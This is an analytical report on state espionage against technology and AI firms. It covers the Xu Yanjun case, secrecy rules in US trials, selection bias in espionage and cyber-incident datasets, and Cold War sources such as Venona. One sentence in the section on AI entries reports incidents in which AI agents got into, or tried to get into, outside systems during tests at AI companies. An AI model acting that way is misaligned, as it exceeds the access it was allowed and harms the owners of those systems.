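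The files showed how the ministry chose what to steal. Xu told the GE engineer that he would ask a research department "what technology is desired". Before a foreign guest arrived, aviation experts from state-owned companies or the Nanjing university met Xu to learn what he wanted. They then assessed what the guest had provided and suggested further questions. In a 2016 recording, Xu said that his leadership wanted material on the American F-22 fighter and that "you can't get it by sitting at home".

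Xu's recruitment methods were patient and fairly ordinary. He looked for engineers with connections to China, paid them to give talks and asked for more later. When the parents of an engineer at the aviation company Fokker lost their home to a development project, Xu arranged help for them, and the engineer then accepted an invitation to share information with a Chinese institute. Xu's colleagues hacked or copied the computers that other guests left in their hotel rooms while at dinner.

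Xu's messages make it unlikely that he was running a business on the side, as the Russian officers in the Yahoo case might have been. When the engineer moved their meeting from Amsterdam to Brussels, Xu objected that visiting another country without his superiors' approval would be serious misconduct. At the trial, his lawyers argued that he had only wanted an academic exchange, which is hard to reconcile with the false names and the advice not to use a GE email address. Before his sentencing, they told the judge that he had been doing his job and was not "a rogue operator".

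#### Why the evidence could be public

Prosecutors could show all this because it came from sources they could reveal: a company served with a warrant, phones that police had seized, a cooperating witness and GE. The FBI would not tell the New York Times how it had learned about the engineer's trip to Nanjing. If that first lead came from secret intelligence, prosecutors did not need to use it, because the undercover operation had produced new evidence. They also charged Xu only with conspiracy and attempt, which do not require proof of a real trade secret.

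An AI company that discovers a theft months later cannot offer investigators the same opportunity. The thief may have no reason to contact anyone at the company again, and the only remaining record of the order to steal may be an intercepted communication.

#### What the verdict did not decide

The jurors had to agree that Xu had joined a conspiracy and that one of its members had done something to advance it, but they did not have to agree on which act. The verdict is therefore not a finding that Xu directed the hacking of Safran, the French engine maker in the "horse" message. The messages are the source to cite for that claim.

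For sentencing, the judge estimated the loss Xu had intended at $50,094,000, but did not find that GE had actually lost that amount. The estimate assumed that a Chinese competitor would take 1 percent of GE's commercial engine business for one year. The probation office had proposed $65 million to $150 million, based on the cost of developing an engine.

Press releases are a poorer guide than the exhibits or the opinion. The Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* said that the FBI had taken over the conversation with Xu, "posing as the employee", but an agent told the New York Times that the engineer wrote the messages himself. The release also quotes a prosecutor's prediction that Xu would "spend decades in federal prison", but according to Fox News, President Biden granted him clemency on 22 November 2024 as part of a prisoner swap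 with China. The department updated the page in February 2025 but left the prediction in place, under a general warning that archived information may be outdated. Its January 2026 release on Ding announced seven espionage convictions, all of which the judge overturned in August.

### How the law keeps secrets out of a trial

A defendant in an espionage case may have a right to secret files that could help the defence. Some defendants exploit this by demanding classified material that has little to do with the case, hoping the government will drop the charges rather than disclose it. Lawyers call this graymail. Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) in 1980 to limit graymail while protecting defendants' rights. The U.S. Code's *Classified Information Procedures Act* (2014) sets out most of the procedure.

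1. **Consultation.** Before prosecutors use classified material, even to share it with the defence, they must consult the agency responsible for it, according to the Justice Department's *National Security*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors.

2. **Withholding.** The judge may let prosecutors delete secrets from files they give the defence, replace a document with a summary, or admit the facts that the document would tend to prove. Prosecutors can make this request to the judge alone, and the court then seals what they wrote.

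3. **Notice.** Defendants must say in writing which classified information they expect to reveal. If they don't, the judge can stop them from using it.

4. **A closed hearing.** The judge decides which items the defence can use. If the Attorney General certifies that a public hearing might expose secrets, the public and press cannot attend.

5. **Substitution.** Prosecutors can offer a summary or an admission in place of an item that the judge has allowed. The judge must accept it if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability" to mount a defence.

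6. **Refusal.** If the judge rejects the substitute, the Attorney General can still object to disclosure. The judge must then keep the information secret and normally has to dismiss the case. If dismissal would not serve justice, the judge can drop particular charges, exclude testimony or rule against the government on the issue in question.

An objection by the Attorney General ended the prosecution of Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief accused of lying to investigators about the Iran-Contra affair. Appeals judge Wilkinson said in 1990 that the trial court had then dismissed the indictment with prejudice, so prosecutors could not bring the charges again.

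A ruling against the government on one issue could mislead outsiders more than a dismissal would. If a defendant denies having a foreign handler and the government refuses to release secret files on the question, the judge could treat the denial as established, although the files might show the opposite.

The defendant may not see all the evidence either. The Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024) explains that defence lawyers generally need security clearances to read classified files, and that courts have sometimes barred them from sharing the contents with their clients. CIPA does not apply to civil cases. If an AI company sues a former engineer, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which can keep the evidence out of the case entirely.

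When prosecutors drop a case to protect secrets, one of four senior Justice Department officials must approve the decision, and the department must report it to Congress. Some members of Congress may therefore know about cases that outsiders cannot find.

### Trade secrets and sealed filings

A separate law, 18 U.S.C. § 1835, requires judges to issue whatever orders are needed to keep trade secrets confidential during a prosecution. Without such protection, a company that helped prosecutors could have its secrets exposed in court. But the orders also make it hard for outsiders to judge how serious a theft was. They may learn that an engineer took a training method, but not how much time it would save a competitor.

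Courts can seal individual filings for many other reasons. The appeals court sealed its opinion in Xu's case for fourteen days so that either side could ask for redactions, then published it because neither did. Other filings stay secret. DuCharme (2023), in *United States v. Charles McGonigal*, wrote to a judge on behalf of McGonigal, a former FBI counterintelligence official who had pleaded guilty. The letter's first page is marked "Partially Under Seal" and mentions a "Classified Addendum". The addendum did not necessarily concern a foreign government's secrets, since the defence submitted it and McGonigal had spent years doing classified work for the US government.

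### How a state theft could look like a minor crime

The hypothetical engineer described earlier copied a model's weights on a foreign officer's orders, and an American intelligence agency knows this only from an intercept and a secret source. When the FBI interviews him, he denies copying anything or talking to foreign officials.

Prosecutors have three possible charges. For economic espionage, their only proof of a foreign link is the intercept and the source. They could prove trade secret theft mainly with the company's logs of the transfer. For a charge of making false statements, they would need only the logs and an agent's account of the interview.

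The intelligence agency refuses to release the intercept, so prosecutors leave out the espionage charge. The intercept is still a problem, because in the call the officer also threatened the engineer's parents, which could help his defence. Prosecutors propose a summary that mentions pressure from "another person". The judge finds this too vague, and the agency will not accept anything more specific. Prosecutors offer a deal rather than risk a dismissal, and the engineer pleads guilty to making one false statement.

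In the agreed facts, the engineer admits telling the FBI that he had copied no files, knowing this was untrue. The agreed facts do not mention the officer. Journalists accurately report that he lied about taking his employer's files, and anyone searching the case for a foreign government finds no mention of one.

A criminal charge can reveal little about the espionage behind it, as in the case of Arthur Gau, an engineer at the American company Honeywell. Proto Thema's *A Chinese spy wanted GE’s secrets but the US got China’s instead*, a republished extract from Bloomberg Businessweek, describes how Xu gave him $3,000 in cash in a hotel room in 2016. The next year, Gau emailed slides containing algorithms and sensitive design data for aircraft power units, then gave a private lecture to Xu and several engineers. He pleaded guilty in 2021 to exporting controlled information without a licence,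 an offence that need not involve a foreign intelligence officer. The public knows about his connection to Xu because he testified at Xu's trial. Prosecutors may have chosen the charge to reward his cooperation, not to conceal that connection. The GE engineer who helped catch Xu has no conviction.

### Why a modest charge proves little

Wei Sun, a former engineer at the missile maker Raytheon, also pleaded guilty to a single export offence. The Justice Department's *Former Raytheon Engineer Sentenced for Exporting Sensitive Military Related Technology to China* gives his sentence as 38 months. Gau had contact with an intelligence officer, but that is no reason to assume that Sun did.

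Prosecutors accept pleas to lesser charges for many ordinary reasons, such as a weak witness, a first offence or a crowded court calendar. Suppose that 5 percent of engineers caught copying files work for a state, and that 80 percent of them and 70 percent of the others end up with a minor charge. Of the engineers with a minor charge, less than 6 percent would then work for a state, compared with 5 percent of all those caught.

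A CIPA filing would be a better clue, especially if the victim is an AI company whose own files are not classified. It would suggest that a government agency holds relevant classified information, though that could be a report that found no foreign connection. Involvement by the Justice Department's counterintelligence section is weaker evidence because, under the department's manual, local prosecutors are supposed to consult the section whenever there is a reasonable question about national security. If an engineer copied an AI company's files and then flew to Beijing, prosecutors would probably call the section before they knew whether any government was involved.

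## Counting cases: datasets and selection bias

Several organisations keep lists of espionage cases or hacking operations, and officials and journalists often quote the totals. The totals range from a couple of hundred to several thousand, mainly because the compilers count different things. Every list includes only cases that somebody noticed and made public, so none is a random sample of espionage.

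### How the main lists are built

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, publishes a well-known survey of Chinese espionage against the United States. It lists 224 reported instances from 2000 to February 2023, all from open sources. CSIS set out to exclude spying on other countries, spying on American companies in China, attempts to smuggle controlled goods, and more than 1,200 lawsuits over stolen intellectual property. CSIS describes the survey's focus as Chinese intelligence officers, their agents and covert influence operations, but many entries describe an employee who stole for a Chinese company and mention no intelligence officer.

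Nicholas Eftimiades, the former official who thought Linwei Ding unusually blatant, has a much larger collection of cases than CSIS. It contained 855 cases in February 2025, according to Cooper (2025), and about 900 that April, according to SpyCast's *Understanding Chinese Espionage Through 900 Cases* (2025). His published analyses cover cases worldwide and include export offences, which probably explains much of the gap.

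The other main lists cover hacking, so they leave out most cases of engineers copying files from their employers. CSIS's *Significant Cyber Incidents* goes back to 2006 and includes attacks on government agencies, defence companies and high-tech companies, and economic crimes that cost more than a million dollars.

The *Cyber Operations Tracker*, run by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in New York, lists hacking since 2005 that CFR suspects was state-sponsored. CFR started from existing lists, including CSIS's incident list and one by Kaspersky, and added news stories and security firms' reports. An incident that appears in both the tracker and CSIS's list may therefore have only one source. CFR promised quarterly updates, but the latest appears to be Segal and Fendorf's *New Entries in the CFR Cyber Operations Tracker*, dated February 2025, which covers incidents made public by June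 2024.

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) is an academic project with stricter written rules for including incidents. According to EuRepoC's *Methodology*, an incident must have compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system, and somebody must have reported it publicly. It must also have a political dimension, such as a government victim, a suspected state sponsor or a public political dispute. Since February 2023, EuRepoC has also included every incident against critical infrastructure, whoever was responsible.

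Political scientists built the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID) to study how pairs of rival states, such as the US and China, use hacking against each other. Version 2.0 covers 2000 to 2020. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* explains that the compilers relied on public attribution and that including an incident does not mean the US government had attributed it.

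| List | What it covers | Period | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS survey | Reported Chinese espionage against the US | 2000 to February 2023 | 224 |
| Eftimiades's collection | Chinese espionage and related offences worldwide | Updated to at least 2025 | About 900 |
| CSIS incident list | Major attacks and costly economic crimes | Since 2006 | No total given |
| CFR tracker | Hacking with a suspected state sponsor | Since 2005 | No total given |
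| EuRepoC | Politically significant hacking, and all attacks on critical infrastructure | Since 2000 | 4,817 in October 2026 |
| DCID 2.0 | Hacking between rival states | 2000 to 2020 | 433 |

The EuRepoC figure comes from its page *The Cyber Threat Landscape*, which changes daily. The fixed version for researchers, *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, has 3,416 incidents that began before 2025. Hoaxlines' *CFR Cyber Operations Tracker lists 147 operations for 2022* gives CFR's count for one year, nearly twice the 76 that CFR reported for 2019.

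### Why the totals differ

A total depends heavily on what its compilers count as one case. The CSIS survey has a single entry for the theft of data from more than 30,000 organisations through Microsoft's email software. The choice can also reverse a trend. Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger (2026), in *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, used EuRepoC's data to compare two years of hacking against the EU. The number of operations fell 15 percent, from 211 in 2024 to 179 in 2025, but the number of targets they affected rose 9 percent, from 357 to 388.

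Compilers also change their rules. The 2014 version of CSIS's *Significant Cyber Incidents Since 2006* limited its list to "successful attacks". The 2025 version instead described a focus on state actions, espionage and attacks with losses above a million dollars, and the 2026 version dropped that wording. The 2014 rule would have excluded a September 2026 entry about AI agents that apparently failed to get into Library and Archives Canada.

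EuRepoC's total rose from 1,643 incidents in April 2023 (EuRepoC, 2023) to 2,889 in May 2024 (EuRepoC, *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents V.1.2*, 2024). A record covering more than two decades grew by 76 percent in about a year, probably in part because of the new rule on critical infrastructure. The growth doesn't mean that state hacking rose by the same amount. EuRepoC had attributed none of the six newest incidents on its front page in October 2026, which included breaches of an Italian town council and the Tokyo metro.

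Some of the differences come from mistakes. At least eight cases appear twice in the CSIS survey. Peter Kisang Kim, an engineer who stole chip designs from Broadcom, has one entry for being charged and another for being sentenced. A theft of Space Shuttle data from NASA is described in the same words under April 2005 and April 2006. Removing the repeats would reduce the total to at most 216. Another entry concerns two men accused of laundering cryptocurrency for North Korean hackers, which is not Chinese espionage.

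CSIS also treats dropped cases inconsistently. Its survey still lists Baimadajie Angwang, a New York police officer accused of acting as a Chinese agent, although prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2023, a month before the survey's last entry. It omits Gang Chen, an MIT engineer whose case prosecutors dropped a year earlier. The survey also states as fact that the Pangang Group tried to steal DuPont's pigment process. Prosecutors dropped that accusation more than three years after the survey's last entry.

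People often repeat totals without saying what they cover. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *THREAT SNAPSHOT* (2025) counted more than 60 cases of Chinese espionage on American soil in four years, but that count includes repression of dissidents and obstruction of justice. The headline of The Record Online's *House report* put those 60 cases beside 224 espionage incidents "in three years". The 224 figure matches CSIS's total for 23 years. If it came from CSIS, the headline overstated the annual rate almost eightfold.

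### How few entries concern AI

Only three of the 224 entries in the CSIS survey are clearly about AI. One concerns APT41, whose targets included machine-learning companies, and the other two concern engineers accused of stealing Apple's self-driving car technology. A broader count could add the Peter Kisang Kim case, which involved data-centre chips, and a scientist's theft of an algorithm from the farming company Monsanto, for a total of five, or about 2 percent. The survey ends before the public learned of the OpenAI intrusion or the charges against Ding, so it contains almost nothing about the years when AI models became most valuable.

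CSIS's incident list is more current. Ten of its 37 entries from April to September 2026 involve AI. Several describe AI agents that got into outside systems, or tried to, during tests at AI companies, and two describe hackers who used AI as a tool. Another covers the TA419 emails to AI policy experts. Only one entry includes an accusation that a state obtained AI research. In that case, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that more than 100 academics in the UK had unknowingly contributed to projects linked to China's Ministry of State Security, in areas that included AI. The entry on a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, mentions exposed internal datasets but does not attribute the break-in to a government. None of the 37 entries describes a state stealing a model.

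### How skilled thieves distort a sample

Suppose AI companies suffer 100 thefts. Trained agents carry out 30 of them for governments, and amateurs carry out the other 70 for private reasons. The companies catch 10 percent of the trained agents and 40 percent of the amateurs.

| Kind of theft | Thefts | Chance of detection | Detected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-directed | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| Private | 70 | 40% | 28 |
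| Total | 100 | – | 31 |

Three of the 31 detected cases are state-directed, so an outsider sees a share of about 10 percent when the true share is 30 percent. A longer list would not correct this error. With 10,000 thefts and the same detection rates, the outsider would have 3,100 cases and still see a share of about 10 percent.

The true odds that a theft is state-directed are 30 to 70. Companies are only a quarter as likely to catch a trained agent as an amateur, so the odds among detected cases are a quarter of the true odds, or 3 to 28. An analyst who knew this ratio could multiply the three state cases by four, get 12 to 28, and recover the true share of 30 percent. But an analyst cannot work out the ratio from the 31 cases alone. One who guessed that amateurs were twice as likely to be caught would estimate a state share of 18 percent, and one who guessed ten times would estimate 52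 percent.

The example also assumes that states use only trained agents, but Xu Yanjun recruited ordinary engineers. If amateurs carried out half of the 30 state-directed thefts, and companies caught them as often as they caught other amateurs, the state share of detected cases would be 21 percent. The public record is therefore a better guide to states that recruit clumsy insiders than to states that send professionals. The calculation also assumes that investigators can tell when a thief they catch was working for a state, but often they can't.

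### How scrutiny distorts a sample

Closer scrutiny of one group has the opposite effect, making its share of the cases too large. Suppose engineers of one nationality commit 20 of 100 thefts. If employers detect 30 percent of all thefts, they find 6 by that group and 24 by others, so the group's share of the cases is 20 percent, the same as its share of the thefts. If employers instead check that group's downloads more closely and detect 60 percent of its thefts but only 15 percent of the others, they find 12 of each, and the group's share of the cases rises to half.

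The employers may take this as proof that their suspicion was justified. If they then watch the group even more closely, and catch 80 percent of its thieves and 10 percent of other thieves, its share rises to two thirds, even though the engineers' behaviour has not changed. Closer scrutiny of innocent people can also produce more false accusations, which would raise the share further.

A single list can include too few trained agents and too many ordinary thieves of the nationality that investigators watch. Counting every Chinese defendant as a case of state espionage might produce a plausible total, but most of the people counted would not be state agents.

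### What studies of prosecuted people show

Studies of defendants provide the best evidence of how scrutiny affects the record. In *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), the legal scholar Andrew Kim examined a random sample of cases under the Economic Espionage Act, which made economic espionage and trade secret theft federal crimes. The sample contained 187 people charged between 1997 and 2015, and Kim inferred their ethnicity from their names. People of Chinese heritage made up 17 percent of the defendants before 2009 and 52 percent from 2009 to 2015.

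That increase could reflect more theft for Chinese companies, closer scrutiny by employers and the FBI, or both. Kim found that about 21 percent of the Chinese defendants were never proved guilty of espionage or any other serious crime, compared with 11 percent of defendants with Western names. If prosecutors had charged both groups on equally good evidence, the two rates should have been similar. The gap suggests that they charged Chinese defendants on weaker evidence, though the sample is small and the cases may have differed in other ways.

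Kim suggested that as many as one in five accused Chinese spies may have been innocent. That is an upper limit, because a case can fail for reasons other than innocence. For example, the hypothetical engineer who copied a model's weights for a foreign officer, but pleaded guilty only to a false statement, could be counted among the people Kim classed as never proved guilty of a serious crime.

Kim published a larger study in 2021 with the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation. It covered 276 defendants and found that the Justice Department had issued press releases about 80 percent of those with Asian names and 51 percent of those with Western names. A list built from public announcements can therefore overstate the Asian share of cases. At those rates, if prosecutors charged 100 people from each group, press releases would cover 80 people with Asian names and 51 with Western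 names, and a list compiled from them would show an Asian share of 61 percent instead of 50.

MIT Technology Review published a database of cases from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022. For *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (2021), Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao started with the cases on the department's web page and checked them against court records. They found 77 cases, and nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and eight of those included a charge of economic espionage. Many of the others concerned researchers accused of hiding Chinese jobs or funding.

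The programme existed to find cases linked to China, so the 90 percent figure cannot be used to estimate who steals American technology. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, but the rest were not necessarily innocent, since many were in China and out of reach. Two days after the reporters asked the department for comment, it removed 39 defendants from its web page, including some whose cases had failed. A compiler who copied the page after the removal would have got a better-looking record of convictions than one who copied it before.

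*Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), by Katherine Herbig of the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, covers 173 Americans who had spied on their own country, or tried to, since 1947. Among those who began after 1990, two thirds had volunteered and 80 percent had received no payment. These figures describe only the spies who became known. An employee who offers secrets to an undercover FBI agent is caught before any foreign government pays them, while a well-paid recruit with a careful handler may never appear in the data.

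Herbig's later study, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017), covered 209 people, with cases up to 2015. It could not include Manuel Rocha, an American diplomat whom the FBI arrested only in December 2023. US prosecutors say he began working for Cuba in 1981. Such a list is least complete for recent years. AI companies have held very valuable models for only a few years, so somebody who has been stealing from one since 2023 would have gone undetected for much less time than Rocha did.

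### Coding the Ding case

A theft can change category while the facts stay the same. In the Ding case, prosecutors added the espionage charges later, and the judge overturned those convictions after the trial. The table applies each list's rules as if the list were still taking new cases, though the compilers might decide differently.

| List | After the indictments | After the verdict | After the acquittal |
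|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS survey | Included, as a private citizen seeking commercial technology | Included, possibly twice | Still included |
| Eftimiades's collection | Trade secret theft, then economic espionage | Economic espionage | Trade secret theft |
| CSIS incident list | Probably excluded, since Ding did not hack Google | Same | Same |
| CFR tracker | Excluded, since no state link was alleged | Should be excluded | Excluded |
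| EuRepoC | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| DCID | Excluded, since no state ran the theft | Excluded | Excluded |

CFR's rules are the easiest to misapply. CFR defines espionage as obtaining confidential information without the holder's consent, which fits what Ding did, but it also requires a suspected link between the thief and a state. A conviction for economic espionage does not by itself show such a link, because the crime requires no government involvement, but a coder could easily assume that it does.

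It is harder to predict whether EuRepoC would include the Ding case. Ding breached the confidentiality of Google's files, but it is debatable whether an employee's copying is a "cyber incident" as EuRepoC defines it. If it is, the case might qualify, whatever the verdict, because Google counts as critical infrastructure or because politicians took it up.

The answer may also depend on which article the coder reads. In January, the Justice Department said the theft was for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. In August, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) said the jury's verdict was for theft to benefit two Chinese companies. A coder recording the beneficiary would write "state" from the first and "private" from the second. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reported five new names from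 the October sanctions, which a careless compiler could record as five new thefts.

### What the lists can support

The lists are useful for learning which methods spies have used, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a method works. The CSIS survey includes the cases of a man who set up a fake consulting company to recruit people with security clearances, and of hackers who put malware into a widely used tool for managing PCs. An AI company can defend itself against both methods without knowing how common they are.

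They can also support minimum counts if someone first removes the repeats and the failed cases. The minimum depends on what is being counted. Ding's case counts as a proven theft of AI secrets, but not as a theft that a government is known to have directed. Getting from a minimum to a total requires an independent estimate of how many cases go undetected.

Trends are much less reliable, partly because CSIS dates many entries by when a case became public. A UN aviation agency was hacked in late 2016, for example, but the entry appears under February 2019. CSIS points to a sharp dip in reported espionage after the Obama–Xi agreement of September 2015, and its survey has ten entries for 2015, four for 2016 and eleven for 2017. The dip may be real, since FireEye saw a fall in Chinese intrusions around the same time, but the survey alone cannot show when the hacking fell. CSIS also warns that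 the increase in cases after 2009 might reflect more espionage or just more reporting.

National shares are even less reliable, because they depend on which countries' news the compilers read. CFR attributes 77 percent of suspected state operations to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but it acknowledges that its sources favour English-speaking countries, and it also relies on security firms that seldom accuse their own governments. The University of Maryland's database provides an unusually clear test of this problem for the victims' countries. In 2025, Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn added a news monitoring service that covers more than 65 languages, as they describe in *The University of Maryland’s Cyber Events Database 2.0*. The US share of recorded incidents was 48.8 percent from 2014 to 2024 and 36.9 percent afterwards. Harry and colleagues think the drop probably came from better coverage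 of other countries, not a change in whom hackers attack. If reading more foreign news can move the US share by 12 percentage points, a difference of a few points between two countries in any of these lists could easily result from the compilers' choice of sources.

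## Venona, the Mitrokhin archive and other late revelations

Researchers can estimate how many cases are missing from the published lists by comparing them with a second record, preferably one the spies kept themselves. Outsiders have obtained a few such records from the Cold War, which give some idea of how much espionage went undetected at the time.

### How Venona worked

Venona was the code name for a US Army project to read Soviet telegrams. It began in February 1943, after an intelligence officer, Carter Clarke, heard rumours of secret peace talks between Stalin and Hitler. Analysts found no such talks, but they discovered that many supposedly diplomatic telegrams were reports from Soviet spies in America to the Moscow headquarters of the intelligence service later named the KGB.

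A Soviet clerk used a codebook to turn words into four-digit groups, then added random digits from a "one-time pad", a booklet that only the sender and receiver had. Nobody can break this system if each page is used only once. But *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996) reports that in early 1942 the KGB's printers duplicated more than 35,000 pages and bound the copies into different pads.

Suppose a clerk adds the random digits 8856 to the group 4127, digit by digit and without carrying, and gets 2973. If another clerk adds the same random digits to 3350, he gets 1106. An analyst who subtracts 1106 from 2973 in the same way gets 1877, which is also the difference between 4127 and 3350, because the random digits cancel out. If the analyst guesses that the first group is 4127, the second must be 3350, and the guess is more plausible if clerks often used both groups. The analysts then had to work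 out what each group meant, because they had no copy of the codebook for the 1944 and 1945 messages.

The Venona codebreakers could read only messages enciphered with a one-time-pad page that was also used for another message, so their success varied greatly. NSA's *Venona Story* gives these figures for telegrams to Moscow.

| Sender | Year | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| KGB, New York | 1942 | 1.8% |
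| KGB, New York | 1943 | 15% |
| KGB, New York | 1944 | 49% |
| KGB, Washington | 1945 | 1.5% |
| Naval intelligence, Washington | 1943 | About 50% |

The drop from 49 percent to 1.5 percent is partly because the two figures come from different cities. The record is thinnest for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. In 1940 its New York office sent about 992 messages and the KGB's sent about 335, but the analysts could read none of the messages from that year. They also never broke the separate system that presumably carried the GRU's espionage reports from Washington.

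### 349 contacts and few prosecutions

In *Venona*, Haynes and Klehr (2017) count 349 American citizens, immigrants and permanent residents who had covert relationships with Soviet intelligence. Investigators matched fewer than half of them to real names, although they had the spies' telegrams and worked on them until 1980. Most of the unidentified cover names in the New York KGB traffic appear three times or fewer, so investigators had little evidence for identifying them.

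Dividing 349 by the share of messages read is not a valid way to estimate the full number of contacts. If each message had an independent 49 percent chance of being read, an agent who appeared in ten messages would escape notice about 0.1 percent of the time. If the chance were 1.5 percent, that figure would be 86 percent. Busy agents in New York in 1944 are therefore probably in the count already, while many agents in Washington in 1945 may not be.

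Haynes and Klehr name six people who were prosecuted: Judith Coplon, Julius Rosenberg, David Greenglass, Klaus Fuchs, Jack Soble and Robert Soblen. Courts also convicted Ethel Rosenberg, the courier Harry Gold and some others, a few of them only of perjury. Even 20 prosecutions would be less than 6 percent of 349. Most of the other people investigators identified lost their government jobs or their access to secrets.

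Theodore Hall, a young physicist at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, was never charged. Greenglass, a machinist there, confessed, but Hall did not confess when the FBI questioned him, and the government's only direct evidence against him was in the secret telegrams. His case resembles that of the hypothetical engineer, whom prosecutors could not charge with espionage without revealing an intercept.

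In 1956, the FBI official Alan Belmont considered whether prosecutors could use Venona in court. Schneir and Schneir, two writers on the Rosenberg case, report that he wanted to keep the Soviets from learning how many codes the Americans had broken. He also expected defence lawyers to object that the telegrams were hearsay, since they recorded what one Soviet officer had told another about the defendant. History News Network points out that the fear of alerting Moscow was largely unnecessary. The KGB had an agent, William Weisband, in the office where the analysts worked, and its British agent Kim Philby received summaries of their translations. The American public did not see the telegrams until 1995.

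### How many atomic spies people knew about

In a secret memo in August 1950, the codebreakers' agency, AFSA (1950), said that investigators had identified and arrested "all major figures" in the ring that spied on the atomic bomb project. But Hall was still free, and Haynes and Klehr consider him a far more valuable source than Greenglass.

When the Rosenbergs went on trial in 1951, the public knew of two Soviet sources on the American bomb project, Fuchs and Greenglass. Venona contains three more, Hall and two people with the cover names Fogel and Quantum. Two others have since come to light. In 2007, Russia honoured George Koval, a GRU agent who had worked on the project, and in 2019 Klehr and Haynes identified Oscar Seborer, another spy at Los Alamos. Adding Koval and Seborer lowers the share known in 1951 from two in five (40 percent) to two in seven (29 percent), and another discovery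 would lower it again.

According to Haynes and Klehr, many commentators and perhaps most academic historians had concluded by the 1980s that Soviet espionage in America had been minor. Haynes and Klehr opposed that view, but Athan Theoharis, a historian known for criticizing the FBI, also accepted that the Venona telegrams were "conclusive evidence" of Soviet espionage in his chapter *The Soviet Espionage Threat* (Federation of American Scientists). Historians who relied on the public record had badly underestimated the scale of the espionage.

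### The Mitrokhin and Vassiliev notes

Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, spent about twelve years secretly copying foreign intelligence files by hand. In 1992, after American officials had turned him away, he took his notes to Britain. One of the agents in them was Melita Norwood, a secretary at a British metals research association who had passed atomic research to Moscow. She also appears in Venona under the cover name Tina, but the analysts could not identify her. The British authorities did not prosecute her, and the public learned about her only in 1999, more than sixty years after the KGB recruited her.

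Mitrokhin had no original documents or photographs of them, so outsiders cannot check his notes for copying errors, and a court would have trouble accepting them as evidence. Investigators could still use them as leads. The notes pointed the FBI to Robert Lipka, a former NSA clerk who had sold secrets in the 1960s. An FBI agent posing as a Russian officer got Lipka to discuss his past, and Lipka pleaded guilty in 1997.

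Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, copied a different set of files in Moscow between 1993 and 1996, with official permission. His notebooks fill more than 1,115 pages and show that over 500 Americans assisted Soviet intelligence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Notebooks lift veil on Cold War spying* (2009). That is at least 43 percent more than the Venona count, but the difference does not measure how many wartime spies Venona missed, because the two lists overlap and the notebooks also cover the 1930s.

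Neither set of notes gives a ratio of known to hidden spies. Calculating one would require knowing when Western agencies first suspected each person, which the notes usually can't show.

### Disputed names

Investigators can match a cover name to the wrong person. The Nation's *Three Gentlemen of Venona* includes a letter pointing out that investigators first identified the agent "Antenna" as Joseph Weichbrod. They settled on Julius Rosenberg in 1950. Part of the difficulty was a telegram whose first 24 code groups nobody could read at first. Without them, the translator Meredith Gardner thought the telegram described Antenna. Once analysts recovered the groups, they saw that Antenna was describing a friend he wanted to recruit.

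The most famous dispute concerns Alger Hiss, a State Department official convicted of perjury in 1950 for denying that he had passed documents to a Soviet agent. In a telegram of March 1945, a KGB officer reported on "Ales", who had worked for the GRU continuously since 1935. American analysts concluded that Ales was "probably" Hiss. Lowenthal, a lawyer who had helped in Hiss's defence, argued that the description did not fit Hiss, because Ales led a small group and supplied mainly military information, whereas Hiss's accusers said he worked largely alone and took diplomatic papers.

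Those differences are real, but a KGB officer writing about another service's agent could easily have got details wrong. Vassiliev's notes also identify Hiss as a Soviet source, which makes the case against him much stronger. The dispute hardly affects a count of spies, because Ales was a Soviet agent whether or not he was Hiss.

Disputes over a contact's actions matter much more, because they can remove a case from the count. *A newsworthy history of Soviet espionage* (Flanders, 2009) describes the argument over I. F. Stone, an American journalist who appears in Vassiliev's notes. Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev concluded that Stone had been a source, talent spotter and courier for the KGB in the late 1930s. Several of his biographers replied that the three had read too much into his dealings with Soviet officials. KGB officers had an incentive to exaggerate, since reporting that they had recruited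 a well-known journalist looked better to Moscow than reporting that they had met him for lunch.

The files also show that contemporaries, who had missed many spies, accused some of the wrong people. In 1954 the US government withdrew the security clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run Los Alamos, but Flanders reports that Vassiliev's notes show Oppenheimer did not pass the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. Senator Joseph McCarthy accused George Marshall, Truman's secretary of state, of taking part in a Communist conspiracy, but Haynes and Klehr find no basis for this in Venona.

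### Farewell and the technology collectors

*Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996) describes a case much closer to AI espionage. In 1970, the KGB set up a unit called Directorate T to acquire Western science and technology. Its officers abroad, known as Line X, worked from lists of what Soviet ministries and the arms industry wanted.

Gus Weiss, a White House official, was one of the few Americans who suspected an organised Soviet campaign. About a third of the 100 members of one visiting Soviet agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. A Soviet guest at Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. When Weiss and his colleagues asked intelligence officials to investigate, the officials replied that there was "no evidence" of a grand design and that this was "not usual Soviet practice". No US agency had orders to collect intelligence on the subject at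 the time, so the lack of evidence did very little to show that no campaign existed.

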